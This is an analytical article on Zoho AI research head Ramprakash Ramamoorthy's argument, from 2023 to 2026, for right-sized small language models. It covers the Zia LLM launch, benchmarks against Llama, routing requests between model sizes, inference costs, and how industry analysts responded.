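# Ramprakash Ramamoorthy's case for small, domain-specific AI models in business

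## Who Ramamoorthy is and how the argument began, 2023 to 2024

Ramprakash Ramamoorthy directs AI research at Zoho, an Indian maker of business software, and at ManageEngine, the Zoho division whose products help companies manage their computers, networks and help desks. Since 2023 he has argued that most business tasks do not need a giant general-purpose AI model. He thinks companies do better with the smallest model that handles a given task well enough, as long as it can use the company's own data. Zoho calls this right-sizing. His position has changed more than once. In April 2023 he doubted that large language models would matter much to corporate IT, but within about a year his team was working on large language models of its own.

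A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous body of text to write, summarise and answer questions on almost any subject. It stores what it learns in its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, in billions (B). Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference. The SE Radio podcast episode *Sunil Mallya on Small Language Models* (2025) gives the common case for smaller models. Large models can handle complex writing across many subjects but need huge clusters of processors. A small language model, after further training on examples from one field (fine-tuning), can be accurate within that field and fast enough for real-time use. "Small" has no fixed meaning, but one common definition is up to roughly 10B parameters.

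Ramamoorthy started Zoho's AI research in 2011 as an intern fresh out of college, and his first colleague joined him only in 2015, he recalled in Futurum Group's 2024 video interview, *Zoho's Strategy for Tackling AI Challenges in the Enterprise*. According to a Zoho staff profile, the team later grew to over 100 engineers in three Indian cities and Querétaro, Mexico, and its software answers more than five billion requests a month. Most of the engineers were not specialists when they joined. Zoho hired programmers and gave them time to learn data science, after finding that the reverse did not work. By 2026 Ramamoorthy was Head of Zoho Labs, according to Frost & Sullivan's *How Zoho Is Building Contextual, Privacy-First AI for Real Business Workflows* (2026).

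Ramamoorthy's employer, Zoho, is large and privately held. Forrester's *ZohoDay 2026* (2026) lists a million customer organisations, 150 million users, 19,000 employees and over 60 applications, from sales records to payroll. Chakraborty, in *ManageEngine looking to bring in AI/ML*, dates ManageEngine to 2002 and counts more than 40 products and 4,500 staff. Zoho runs its own data centres. ManageEngine's president, Rajesh Ganesan, said in Intelligent CIO's *Why large language models are so important for enterprises* (2024) that it adds no surcharge for AI features. Each AI request therefore costs the company money and brings in no extra revenue. That gives Ramamoorthy a commercial reason to favour cheap models, and he argues for them as the company's representative.

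For the first decade his team worked mostly with narrow models, each of which does one job. Analytics India Magazine's *Companies Should Build An R&D-First Culture* gives an example from network monitoring. A traditional alarm goes off when a reading passes a fixed threshold. Ramamoorthy's models instead use past behaviour to work out what is normal for that hour, so a reading that is ordinary at nine on a Monday morning can be suspicious at three on a Saturday. Such a model doesn't need to understand language. When ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, he judged it against models like these.

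### Doubts in 2023

Ramamoorthy was not impressed by LLMs at first. In *How AI Is Shaping Business*, an April 2023 interview in the magazine CXO Insight, he described ChatGPT and similar models as "an enhanced version of Siri or Alexa" and pointed out that Siri and Alexa had done very little for IT departments. He could see niche uses, such as a model that might notice social media traffic surging after five o'clock and amend the company's firewall script to limit it. But he said the models were very large and needed "a ton of training data", whereas ManageEngine had always preferred models with a smaller footprint, which learn from less data and can run on the employee's own machine. He also said his team was not sure how LLMs would work at all in service delivery, the work of answering employees' IT requests.

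The complaint about training data is weaker than it looks, because it applies to companies that want to train a language model from scratch. Most businesses were only ever going to rent a model or fine-tune an existing one, which takes far less data. But the need for data was a real obstacle for Zoho, which likes to build everything itself.

He also worried about privacy. In an interview with Singh (2023) that same month, published as *Businesses need to be Wary of Loopholes in OpenAI's Data Collection*, he warned that ChatGPT users' IP addresses and conversations might reach third parties, and he held users responsible for what they typed into such tools. This worry predated ChatGPT. Around 2017, he and his colleagues had noticed office workers pasting confidential text into free consumer translation and grammar tools, and Zoho built its own versions to keep the text inside its software.

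By May, Ramamoorthy's reasons had become more specific. In his article *State of AI adoption for enterprise IT management in the Middle East* (2023), he praised LLMs for analysis, summary and translation. He still expected narrow models to be "the game changer in IT service management", because LLMs hallucinate (produce statements that are false or absent from their source), are trained on data that goes out of date, and have no information about the company using them.

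Only the first of these three defects is an argument for making a model narrow. A model that sorts help-desk tickets into ten categories can pick the wrong category, but it cannot invent an eleventh. Stale data and missing company knowledge can also be remedied by giving the model the relevant records with each request. This is called grounding, and it is usually done through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the company's documents and adds what it finds to the question for the model to use in its answer. Grounding works on large models as well as small ones and, unlike fine-tuning, does not change the model's parameters.

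Over the following months, the company's position changed. In December, CXO Insight Middle East's *ManageEngine's top 5 predictions in the enterprise IT space for 2024* (2023) reported the company's forecast that businesses would adopt purpose-built LLMs over general-purpose ones. The narrowness of existing AI, presented as a strength in May, was now listed among the problems to solve. At a press briefing on the outlook for 2024, Ramamoorthy said his team was working on its own foundation model, a broadly trained model that serves as the base for more specialised ones, in order to build know-how. Chakraborty, whose account of the briefing is imprecise in places, also reports him saying that LLMs had brought artificial general intelligence quite close.

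In 2024 he told Intelligent CIO that the plan was to adapt these foundation models to one domain at a time, with one LLM for security, another for monitoring and another for service delivery. He expected to compete with OpenAI only in service delivery, where he counted on ManageEngine's direct access to its customers' data. By then he was no longer arguing against language models but about which size of model to use for each task.

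### Four sizes of model

Ramamoorthy set out the scheme in February 2024 at ZohoDay, the company's yearly gathering for industry analysts, in McAllen, Texas. Intellyx's *Zoho Development Stories* (2024) has the full transcript of one conversation there. The scheme starts at the bottom with rules that use no AI. Narrow models come above the rules, and small, medium and large language models come above those.

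Ramamoorthy told Futurum Group that a narrow model that reads the mood of customer-support emails cannot do the same for support chats, and that one that extracts data from invoices fails on any other document. A language model can handle material unlike anything in its training examples. He calls this emergent behaviour, using the term more loosely than researchers, who usually mean an ability that appears only once models pass a certain size. His rule for 2024 was to use narrow models wherever they were good enough, a small language model where the task needed some of this flexibility, and a larger model only when the small one fell short.

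The boundaries between model sizes vary by interview. Opus Research (2024), an analyst firm whose staff attended two Zoho events that year, reported that the three classes of language model range from 3 billion to over 50 billion parameters. In November, *Zoho's AI Director discusses right-sizing AI for business needs* (Watson, 2024) gave figures for the smallest and largest classes but not for the middle one.

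| Source | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellyx, February 2024 | 3–5B | no figure | no figure |
| Intelligent CIO, 2024 | 3–5B | 5–20B | above 20B |
| Opus Research, June 2024 | from 3B | no figure | to over 50B |
| Watson, November 2024 | under 3B, for simple tasks such as receipts | no figure | over 50B, for complex generation |

A fifth figure is probably a mistake. aheadCRM's *The ABC of Zoho AI*, a post by an analyst who interviewed Ramamoorthy at the same ZohoDay, quotes him as saying that a "three to 5 million" model is more than enough to find a merchant's name on a receipt. He more likely said "billion", since the small models he described to Intellyx at the same event, also with merchant names as the example, were a thousand times larger. The quotation has other slips, with models being trained on "energy intensive CPUs", where the sense requires GPUs, and Ramamoorthy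 contributing to "the enrollment", presumably the environment.

The advice to use the smallest model that works is sound whatever the size classes are called, but the claim that a small model is enough for a given task can be tested only if "small" is defined. A 30B model is large on the Intelligent CIO scale but falls between the labelled classes on the November one. The models Zoho released in 2025 had 1.3B, 2.6B and 7B parameters, according to aheadCRM's *Zoho goes all in with AI* (2025), so two of the three were smaller than anything in the small class of early 2024.

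### The expense receipt

Ramamoorthy's favourite illustration of the scheme is the expense claim. An employee on a business trip photographs a receipt, and a narrow model for optical character recognition turns the picture into text. A small language model then identifies the merchant, the date and the total. Even a little understanding of language helps here, because a till receipt often prints the cash the customer handed over as well as the price, and a program that only looks for amounts can take the wrong one.

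When the employee submits the report, a medium-sized model checks it for anomalies by comparing it with what is usual for that traveller and the purpose of the trip. Ramamoorthy used himself as an example for Futurum Group. In one region he organises events and may charge the hire of a whole convention centre to his company card, while in another his spending should be on flights, food and a hotel. Finally, an LLM checks the report against the company's travel policy. The administrator who used to go through hundreds of receipts now looks at perhaps three.

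aheadCRM tells a parallel story about signing a contract. A narrow model checks the incoming message for phishing, a small model translates the document if necessary, a medium one summarises it and flags unusual clauses, and an LLM drafts alternatives to clauses that conflict with company policy. In both chains the LLM keeps its place; it simply comes last. One might quarrel with the assignments. A limit of $200 a night on hotel rooms, another of Ramamoorthy's examples, needs no language model of any size, since a rule can compare two numbers. The LLM earns its keep where the policy is a page of prose and the purchase is an odd one.

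In the same post, Ramamoorthy discussed receipts that carry only a logo and never spell out the merchant's name. He said the share of merchants correctly identified on these receipts had risen from about 75% to 98%. He didn't say how many receipts his team tried or how it chose them, and the figure is a company's report on its own product. The gain came from adding a multimodal model, which takes in pictures as well as text. The older software could read letters, but a logo may have none. The figure shows the benefit of replacing an unsuitable model with a suitable one, but it isn't evidence that a smaller model beats a larger one. If anything, the new model was larger, since Ramamoorthy credited the new ability to "these bigger models" when he told the same story to Intellyx.

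In the cash-and-price example, a language model, even a small one, also improved on a narrow model. Every gain in accuracy that he reported in the receipt story came from moving to a larger model, while the benefit of moving to a smaller one is lower cost.

### The GPU tax

"Larger the model, the better it is," Ramamoorthy told Intellyx, but nobody has infinite computing power. Training a model takes graphics processors (GPUs), which are specialised and expensive chips, but a company trains a model only now and then. Inference, which means using the trained model, happens much more often, for example every time a customer photographs a receipt. If inference also needs GPUs, the customer ends up paying for them through what he calls the "GPU tax". A small enough model can run on CPUs, the ordinary processors found in any server.

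Smaller models need less memory and computation. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, a 3B model takes up about 6 gigabytes of memory, which an office laptop can hold, while a 50B model takes up about 100. In the simplest designs, the processor also has to use every parameter for each word or word-fragment it produces, so a model with a tenth of the parameters needs roughly a tenth of the computation. Ramamoorthy gave no cost figures for this in 2024. He had not always favored ordinary processors; in the April 2023 interview, he wanted to move AI work from the CPU to programmable chips that a company can configure for one kind of job.

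His cost argument also depends on context. He told aheadCRM that a 50B model is enough to rephrase legal statements if it specialises in law, and that domain and context let him reduce the model's size. The idea is plausible. A model that is given the travel policy and the traveller's past claims needs less built-in knowledge, and one used only for contracts does not need to handle poetry. But he gave no measurement of how much context reduces the size needed, and large models can use context too. At Zoholics, Zoho's customer conference in Austin in June 2024, the analyst from Opus Research watched staff demonstrate an upcoming feature that grounded an LLM in a customer's product records.

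Zoho trains its foundation models without customer data, then fine-tunes them for individual customers. Ramamoorthy was firm that what a model learns from one company does not go to another. He said that sharing it would amount to selling a company's data to a competitor who had just signed up. He also argued that combining models of several sizes suits firms with little data of their own, a point that Intelligent Tech Channels repeats.

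Ramamoorthy told Intelligent CIO that bigger models show more emergent behaviour and can answer things they have not seen before, which some uses need. He told Futurum Group that he was not "brushing away" their advantages. Zoho's products reflected this view. Alongside the company's own models, customers could connect LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, among others, to draft emails or summarise support tickets.

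### How analysts responded

The most probing objection came from an interviewer, Cory Johnson, then chief market strategist at Futurum Group. He told Ramamoorthy that a narrow application of AI is harder because the builder must already know what it is for, and that in 2024 most companies were still experimenting to find out. Ramamoorthy agreed that there was a challenge but turned to a different one, how to fit AI into workflows that pass through several departments. Johnson's objection still holds, because a company can only right-size a model for a task that has already been defined. Zoho has thousands of such tasks because it wrote the software in which people do them. A company still looking for its first good use of AI may learn more from one large model that can attempt anything.

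The written reviews were more favorable. aheadCRM found Zoho's outlook refreshingly different from the hype, agreed that LLMs are not the answer to everything, and judged that a chain of smaller models saves resources without making the process less efficient. Opus Research called the approach "smallest best model" and concluded that large and right-sized models both have their place. Both pieces followed Zoho events, where the company had chosen the speakers and demonstrations, and neither analyst tested the models. Intellyx discloses that Zoho was a paying subscriber when the firm published its interview. These responses are evidence that the argument made sense to people who follow the industry, but they are poor evidence on whether a 3B model reads receipts as well as a 50B one.

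Patrick Moorhead, another analyst who discussed the February event, was less persuaded. In Futurum Group's *Zoho Day 2024* (2024), he remarked that Zoho did not seem very impressed with what AI could do, an attitude he had never seen in a software company. He first guessed that Zoho had not worked out how to offer AI cost-effectively, and noted that Zoho, unlike Microsoft, Google, Salesforce and SAP, charged its customers nothing extra for it. On this reading, Zoho prefers small models more because of its pricing than because of anything it has found about business tasks. Ramamoorthy's own remarks partly support Moorhead. He complained to Intellyx that consumer LLMs have no information about the context in which people use them, but he said Zoho turns to smaller models because large ones are expensive to run.

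## Zoho builds its own small language models, 2025

At the start of 2025 Ramamoorthy still held that not every problem calls for an LLM. In Techitup Middle East's *ManageEngine*, an interview from around February, he said LLMs had done very little for corporate IT because they suit ordinary prose, while IT work consists largely of configurations, security settings and executable files. He estimated that LLMs were 80 to 90% accurate and advised companies to start with jobs where 80% is good enough. He added that right-sizing its models spared ManageEngine the expense of GPUs, though its parent company, Zoho, was buying them. On 17 July 2025, at its user conference in Bengaluru, Zoho announced Zia LLM, a family of language models it had trained itself, with 1.3B, 2.6B and 7B parameters.

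### How Zoho made the models

Zoho began the work within the two years before the launch, according to Constellation Research's *Zoho makes big AI move with launch of Zia LLM*. Ramamoorthy told Ghatak, in *Why Enterprise AI won’t be Plug-and-Play*, that the company spent about $20 million on computing hardware between June 2024 and June 2025. Agarwal (2025), in *Zoho's $20-mn AI bet*, reports 256 Nvidia GPUs and quotes Ramamoorthy as saying that Zoho had built the model from scratch and "didn't just fine-tune an open model".

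Zoho's product page, *Zia LLM*, describes a design in the style of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and training sets of 2 to 4 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). According to its press release, Zoho (2025), the company trained each of the three sizes separately for tasks in its own products. These tasks are extracting fields from documents, summarising, answering from retrieved records and writing code. Zoho executives told Agarwal that the training data was open or public and none of it came from customers. The product page also lists proprietary data, without giving its origin.

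The final training run of the 7B model took 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips 50 days, or about 154,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost less than $500,000. Most of the $20 million must have paid for other things, chiefly a cluster that Zoho still owns and can use for the next model. In SecurityBrief Australia's *Zoho backs smaller enterprise LLMs for AI future* (2025), Ramamoorthy said the hard part was setting up the high-performance computing, with engineering help from Nvidia, rather than training the models.

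### The comparison with Llama

Zoho says its Zia LLM 7B outperforms Llama 2 7B and matches Llama 3 8B, two of Meta's open-weight models, on "key benchmarks". Two analysts read the results differently. In *Is Zoho's AI Gambit a Masterstroke or a March into a Quagmire?*, Agrawal (2025) put the model above Llama 2 but not yet at the level of Llama 3. In *Zoho Joins Major AI Players by Launching Zia LLM*, written for Info-Tech Research Group, Bellamkonda had it on par with Llama 2 7B and similar to Llama 3 8B. That is odd because, as the chip company Ampere Computing points out, Llama 3 8B beat even the 70B version of Llama 2 on accuracy benchmarks.

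Both models were also old when Zia LLM launched. Llama 2, released in the summer of 2023, was about two years old, and Llama 3 8B, released the following spring, was about fifteen months old. Matching the newer one would be a respectable result for a business-software company's first attempt, but Zoho could have downloaded Llama 3 8B for free.

The jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3 helps Ramamoorthy's general case for small models. In less than nine months, Meta released a model that was about a ninth the size of its predecessor and scored higher, so a task that needs a 70B model one year may need only an 8B model the next. The jump helps the case for companies training their own models much less, since Meta did the work and gave away the result.

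Zoho's better evidence came from speech recognition. Alongside Zia LLM, it announced models that transcribe spoken English and Hindi. Agrawal reports that these 0.2B-parameter models equalled or beat OpenAI's 1.5B-parameter Whisper V3 in Zoho's own tests. Whisper handles about a hundred languages. A model built for only one or two should need fewer parameters, which is the kind of saving right-sizing is meant to produce.

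### What size costs

Ramamoorthy's first reason for keeping the models small was computing cost. He told SecurityBrief Australia that nobody needs an LLM to find an anomaly or the best time to contact a customer, and that companies that use one for such jobs waste computing power and data.

The wasted computation can be estimated from a model's parameter count. Using a parameter takes one multiplication and one addition, so a model of the standard design needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. The last column of the table gives the estimated number of operations for reading a 1,000-token email thread and writing a 100-token summary of it.

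| Model size | Operations per token | Memory at 16 bits | Operations for one email summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 2.6 billion | 2.6 GB | 2.9 trillion |
| 2.6B | 5.2 billion | 5.2 GB | 5.7 trillion |
| 7B | 14 billion | 14 GB | 15.4 trillion |
| 70B | 140 billion | 140 GB | 154 trillion |

Memory, which the table lists at two bytes (16 bits) per parameter, matters as much as arithmetic. An H100 holds 80 GB, so a 7B model fits on one chip with room for the text of many users' requests, while a 70B model in this format needs at least two chips just to hold its parameters. The figures are approximate and leave out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

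### The other reasons

Ramamoorthy also said that small models need less training data. That is true of a narrow model that learns one job from labelled examples, but less clearly true of Zia LLM, where even 2 trillion tokens would give the 7B model more than 280 tokens per parameter. Developers often train small models on far more text than their size requires, because they pay for training once and benefit from the better answers afterwards.

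His next reason was that a 7B model is "generative enough" and yet "bound to the context", meaning that it can write things it has never seen while keeping to the material in front of it. Small size alone doesn't ensure this, since a small model can still garble the document it has been given. Zia LLM keeps to its context mostly because of the software around it, which doesn't depend on the model's size. Zoho writes the prompts, which customers cannot edit, and a search layer restricts each request to records that the employee may see. Bellamkonda goes further than Ramamoorthy and says that using large models for every query increases the chance of hallucination, but offers no measurements.

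Supplying context also takes a lot of work. "AI is not magic—it is plumbing," Ramamoorthy told Ghatak. To attend a press event, he has to file a travel request and then an on-duty request through a separate process, and an AI system with access to only one of them will be of little use. When Zoho automated its own legal and product support, connecting the systems took a long time even though it owned all of them. Ramamoorthy told SecurityBrief Australia that the legal help desk eventually became 20 to 30% more productive, giving the example of someone answering 12 tickets a day instead of 10. He didn't say which model the help desk used.

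Ramamoorthy's two remaining reasons, privacy and independence, depend on who runs the model and would apply to a model of any size. Zoho cannot know what an outside provider does with the data it receives, and does not want to pay one. He said that typical business-software companies hand a large part of their profits to data-centre operators and, increasingly, to model providers. Zoho had avoided the first expense by building its own data centres, a decision he dated to 15 years earlier, and hoped to avoid the second by building its own models.

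An open-weight model on Zoho's own servers would achieve both aims, since no data would leave and no provider would charge for requests. At the launch, Thomas Wieberneit of aheadCRM asked whether the world needed another LLM or whether Zoho could have adapted an open one, and concluded that adapting one would not be the Zoho way. Raju Vegesna, Zoho's chief evangelist, gave a more substantial answer in The Daily Upside's *Why Zoho Built its Own Proprietary Language Model*. He said Zoho has little insight into the data behind other companies' models, so it cannot make promises to customers about them. This is a real difference, though it matters more to the people whose writing ended up in the training data than to a customer whose invoices the finished model processes.

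Ramamoorthy did not recommend Zoho's route to everyone. In *Why Right-Sizing LLMs Is So Important for Channel Partners*, he advised resellers who install business software to "buy and build", combining an existing foundation model with smaller fine-tuned ones. He said the small models are more accurate within a domain, cost less, answer faster and can be deployed locally.

### The 80% estimate

Ramamoorthy told Ghatak that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters can handle around 80% of business use cases, though he gave no data for the figure. He said this was especially true of tasks that come with context, such as summarising sales notes or drafting internal emails.

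It is also unclear whether he meant 80% of the kinds of task a company has, 80% of its requests, or 80% of the value it gets from AI. He also left unclear whether Zoho's largest model counts. Taken literally, "under 7 billion" leaves only the 1.3B and 2.6B models, yet in the same interview he said that a customer-support email might need the 7B one.

Ramamoorthy told Ghatak that Zoho's AI services were handling over 16 billion calls a month, about double the figure for 2024. (Agrawal gives 16 billion for the whole first half of 2025, so one of the two is mistaken.) Vegesna told Constellation Research that Zoho had studied this traffic before designing Zia LLM, and that narrow to smaller models would do for the majority of use cases. Zoho probably has the records to test that estimate by running a sample of the requests on several sizes of model and having people grade the answers.

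Ramamoorthy gave Ghatak a rough rule for choosing a model's size. Ordinary software can read structured data, such as database tables. Smaller models do well on semi-structured material, such as help-desk tickets with a sender and a time attached, and large models are best for unstructured files, such as PDFs and video recordings. This is a sensible first guess, but a one-page PDF letter may be far easier to summarise than a long, angry support ticket.

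### Routing and the second try

Zoho's software, not the user, chooses which size of Zia LLM handles each request. Vegesna told The Daily Upside that the choice depends on the complexity of the query. A request to summarise a paragraph might go to the 1.3B model. If the user clicks thumbs-down on the answer, the system can process the request again on a larger model.

Trying the small model first saves computing power if it handles more than about 19% of requests on its own. Suppose every request goes to the 1.3B model and a share *p* of them goes on to the 7B model. This takes an average of 2.6 + 14*p* billion operations per token, compared with 14 billion for using the 7B model every time. The two are equal when *p* is 11.4 ÷ 14, or about 81%.

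No business would accept that, because the calculation ignores the cost of a bad first answer. In the email summary example, using the 1.3B model instead of the 7B saves about 12.5 trillion operations. If a GPU costs $3 an hour and performs 30 trillion useful operations a second, a deliberately modest assumption, the saving is about 0.035 cents. An employee on $30 an hour who spends ten seconds reading a useless summary costs the company about 8 cents. One extra bad summary in every 240 would cancel the saving.

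The saving also goes to Zoho, which was not yet charging for Zia LLM, while the customer loses the ten seconds. At 0.035 cents per request, Zoho saves roughly $350,000 over a billion requests. Ramamoorthy told Agarwal that Zoho was willing to absorb the cost of AI for now to win adoption, but in a borderline case it still gains from using the smaller model when the larger one would be better for the customer.

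The thumbs-down button is a weak safeguard here. Many people never click such buttons, and someone who asks for a summary has usually not read the original, so they will not notice when a fluent summary leaves out the one important sentence. The retry rate includes only the failures that users notice and report.

### "Larger models still reason better"

When Ghatak raised reasoning and text generation as weak points of small models, Ramamoorthy agreed. "Larger models still reason better," he said, and Zoho was exploring models of up to 100B parameters for reasoning. It was also investing in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A 100B model that uses 10B parameters per token needs about 20 billion operations per token instead of 200 billion, but it still needs 200 GB of memory.

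In its press release, Zoho promised the first increase in model size by the end of 2025. aheadCRM and Bellamkonda name 32B as the next size, and Agrawal reports a promise of 70B within the year. Vegesna told The Daily Upside that a 200B model would follow early the next year. Hardware was an obstacle. Ramamoorthy told SecurityBrief Australia that limits on importing GPUs into some countries had left Zoho with chips in its American data centre and slow deliveries to the others. Having chips in one country only partly solves the problem, because Zoho promises to keep customers' data on its own servers.

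These plans fit Ramamoorthy's definition of right-sizing. His 2024 scheme included large models, and NVIDIA's *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers* described Zoho as preparing to train "narrow, small, medium and large models" well before Zia LLM appeared. Bigger models give the router more sizes to choose from, and routing still keeps computing costs down. If a 7B model handles 80% of requests and a 70B model handles the rest, the average is about 39 billion operations per token, 72% less than if the 70B model handled everything.

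In that example, though, the large model does over 70% of the computing for a fifth of the requests. That fifth may include much of what companies most want from AI. In 2025 Zoho was also launching agents, programs that use a language model to look things up in several systems and carry out a series of actions, and it planned a separate model for reasoning. Such work depends on the ability that Ramamoorthy conceded is weaker in small models. His concession therefore limits the popular version of his argument, that a 7B model is all a business needs. The remaining claim covers only the easy majority of requests, and its importance depends on how much the other requests are worth.

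### Responses in 2025

Most analysts approved of the strategy but wondered whether Zoho could sustain it. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research thought in-house models were right for a company focused on privacy and cost, but said Zoho now had to show it could keep up with the competition. Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Zoho Unveils Zia LLM, No‑Code Agent Studio, and Open Agent Interoperability*, called right-sizing a good step towards using models efficiently. He shared Mueller's doubt because companies that only develop models do not have to divide their investment among dozens of other products. He also wanted Zoho to demonstrate its commitment to safety and governance. His firm, Futurum, discloses that it does or has done paid work for many technology companies, including those in the article.

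Bellamkonda was warmer and saw a competitive advantage for Zoho's customers. Agrawal put "quagmire" in his title but ended up admiring the plan. He warned, though, that larger companies might outpace Zoho. His worry is well founded, because Zoho had chosen a fifteen-month-old model as its target.

Bloor Research's *Zoho delivers a new AI ecosystem but is it explainable* questioned why a business would use a language model. It argued that because an LLM cannot give a reliable account of how it reached an answer, someone has to check the answer by conventional analysis, so the company might as well use that analysis alone. Sujatha Iyer, who leads Zoho's work on AI in security, largely agreed. She recommended checking facts with deterministic methods, which always give the same result for the same input, and reserving LLMs for jobs like summarising meetings. Ramamoorthy had been saying something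 similar since 2023.

Indian business and technology coverage mostly repeated what Zoho's executives said, and no critical assessment from that press has come to light. There is also little evidence from users. Zenatta, a consultancy that works with Zoho's software, gave Zia LLM and ChatGPT the same prompt inside Zoho's customer-records program, asking each to prepare a salesperson for a first call with a property company. *Zoho Zia LLM vs ChatGPT Comparison* reports no major difference, though Zia's headings were slightly tidier. Zenatta used only one prompt and didn't score the answers, so the comparison is weak evidence.

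It is unclear which model Zenatta tested. Zoho had offered a model it called Zia LLM in that program since about the end of 2024, months before the official launch, and described it in *Introducing Zia LLM* as "our in-house Large Language Model". Zoho later retitled the post *Smart Prompt is now powered by Zia*, and its opening now describes a "natively hosted" model, which could also describe another company's model running on Zoho's servers.

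Zoho's *How We Use AI*, an undated page from when the company was still building its own models, lists Meta's Llama 3.1 as Zoho's "primary model" for customers' immediate needs. Zoho relied mainly on careful prompts. Where those fell short, it used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. The listed features include summaries of chats, support tickets and contracts, and drafts of emails and replies, which are everyday tasks for which Ramamoorthy recommended small models.

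## Open-weight models and the move to running models cheaply, 2026

In 2026 Ramamoorthy added a second argument for small models, besides cost: people can more easily explain what the models do. He made it in interviews at ZohoDay26, that year's gathering for analysts, in Austin. Annand and Randall mostly paraphrase this claim in *From Digital Maturity to AI Value*. Frost & Sullivan also heard him call smaller, purpose-built models more explainable.

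Annand and Randall use the example of a purpose-built spam filter, which can look at the age of the sender's domain, the structure of the links, the message headers and patterns in the HTML. If it blocks a genuine invoice, an engineer can find out which of these features led to the decision and adjust the filter. This is a good argument for narrow models with a few named variables, but it doesn't apply to small language models. A 7B model has seven billion parameters, and they aren't labelled with variables such as domain age. Researchers may find it easier to study than a 70B model, but that doesn't help an engineer find out why it blocked an invoice.

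### The layered design for IT operations

Ramamoorthy's design for ManageEngine mostly avoids this difficulty because the language model comes last and does very little. He thinks large language models are badly suited to raw IT data, so other software does the analysis.

Suppose a payroll program slows down on the last day of the month. The software's bottom layer is a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. It records which server runs payroll, which database that server reads from, and which storage unit holds the database. Narrow models then compare each machine's readings with its usual state. The payroll server is normal, but the storage unit is three times slower than usual. A forecasting model estimates that the unit will be full by evening. The software follows the links in the graph and identifies the storage unit as the likely cause. It uses a language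 model, of 7B to 8B parameters, only at the end, to summarize these findings in a sentence or two for the engineer on duty.

Ramamoorthy argues that this reduces the risk of hallucination and helps less experienced engineers. The claim about hallucination is plausible because the language model only has to rephrase a few lines. Ordinary software can also check that every machine name and number in the summary appears in the findings, though a summary that swaps cause and effect would be harder to catch.

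The lower layers can fail too. If someone moved payroll to another server last week and nobody updated the graph, the engineer will get a clear but wrong explanation. Keeping the graph current takes work that a comparison of computing costs between a 7B and a 70B model doesn't include.

The 8B figure is weak evidence that Zoho was using Meta's Llama 3.1 rather than its own Zia models, which stopped at 7B. Llama 3.1 comes in an 8B version, and Zoho once listed it as its primary model.

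In the same interviews, Ramamoorthy told companies to organize their software before expecting much from AI. Annand and Randall give the example of a program that assigns support tickets. It needs data on who is on leave, who is overloaded, who reports to whom and how soon the customer's contract requires an answer, and these facts usually sit in different systems. Frost & Sullivan report that a chatbot alone was not enough at Zoho's own legal help desk. The advice is sensible, but it also benefits Zoho, which sells a suite of connected applications and says that loosely joined products from several vendors create clutter.

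### "I think that train has passed"

In June 2026 Ramamoorthy spoke at DevSparks, a conference for software developers run by the Indian media company YourStory. He said his team had spent five years on translation models for 15 language pairs, and that free models covering 90 pairs overtook theirs in 2023. He said of training models, "I think that train has passed."

Ramamoorthy was shifting the lab's main work from training models to running them cheaply, including open-weight models trained by other companies. He kept a small in-house model for everyday tasks and remained frugal with computing. Zoho already had some experience running other companies' models. Constellation Research reported in 2025 that Zoho was hosting Llama and two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Qwen.

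Free models overtook the lab's translation work in 2023, before it trained its own language models and before Zoho spent about $20 million on computing hardware in the year to June 2025. Ramamoorthy's lab had therefore already seen the risk of building its own models, which makes Zia LLM harder to justify. But there is a reasonable defence, since the hardware can run anybody's models and a team that has trained a model from scratch probably understands better how to run one. Frost & Sullivan report that Zoho saw model development partly as a way to deepen its technical skills, which is close to the reason Ramamoorthy gave at the end of 2023.

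His new position is harder to reconcile with what his colleague Raju Vegesna told The Daily Upside. Vegesna compared AI companies without their own models to "car companies that don't make their engines". His objection that Zoho couldn't see the data other companies' models were trained on still applies in 2026, since most open-weight models are released without it.

The translation story is also evidence against training a narrow model in-house for a task that many other people want done. The team had a well-defined task and five years to work on it, but a model it could have downloaded did better. The evidence is weaker for spotting faults in one company's network, because nobody outside the company is likely to release a free model of what is normal there.

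Ramamoorthy also mentioned that his engineers write code with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and debug with Opus, a larger Claude model. This is right-sizing of a sort, with the more expensive model kept for the harder job. But Sonnet almost certainly has far more than 7 billion parameters, and Anthropic charges for its use. Although Ramamoorthy had objected to outside providers a year earlier, Zoho had decided that one was worth paying for, at least for programming.

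### Making a model cheap to run

Ramamoorthy named four techniques for cutting the cost of inference: selective quantization, key-value cache management, continuous batching and speculative decoding. Zoho did not invent these techniques, and they all work on models that others have trained.

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. A 7B model takes about 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter and about 3.5 GB at 4 bits, plus a little for the scale factors that turn the short codes back into usable numbers. The smaller model also runs faster, because the chip has to read all the parameters from memory to write each token for one user. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, which allows at most about 240 tokens a second for the 16-bit version and about 960 for the 4-bit version.

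The rounding can make the answers worse, and it affects some parts of a model more than others. Selective quantization leaves the sensitive parts unrounded. If a tenth of the parameters stay at 16 bits and the rest are reduced to 4, the model takes up about 4.6 GB.

A language model refers back to earlier tokens every time it writes a new one, so it stores intermediate results for them in a key-value cache to avoid processing them all again. In a standard 7B design, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or 2.1 GB for a conversation of 4,000 tokens. An 80 GB chip holding a 14 GB model has room for about 31 such conversations. Shrinking the model to 3.5 GB raises this only to about 36, because with that many conversations the cache takes up far more memory than the parameters.

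Good cache management allocates memory in small blocks as the text grows, instead of reserving space in advance for text the model may never generate. It also lets requests that begin with the same text share that part of the cache. This should suit Zoho, which writes the prompts for its products itself and sends the same instructions repeatedly.

The choice of model also affects the size of the cache. Llama 3 8B needs only a quarter as much cache per token as it would with the standard design. Zoho describes Zia LLM's design as GPT-3-style. If that includes the standard cache design, the free Llama model could serve more long conversations per chip than Zia LLM, despite having more parameters.

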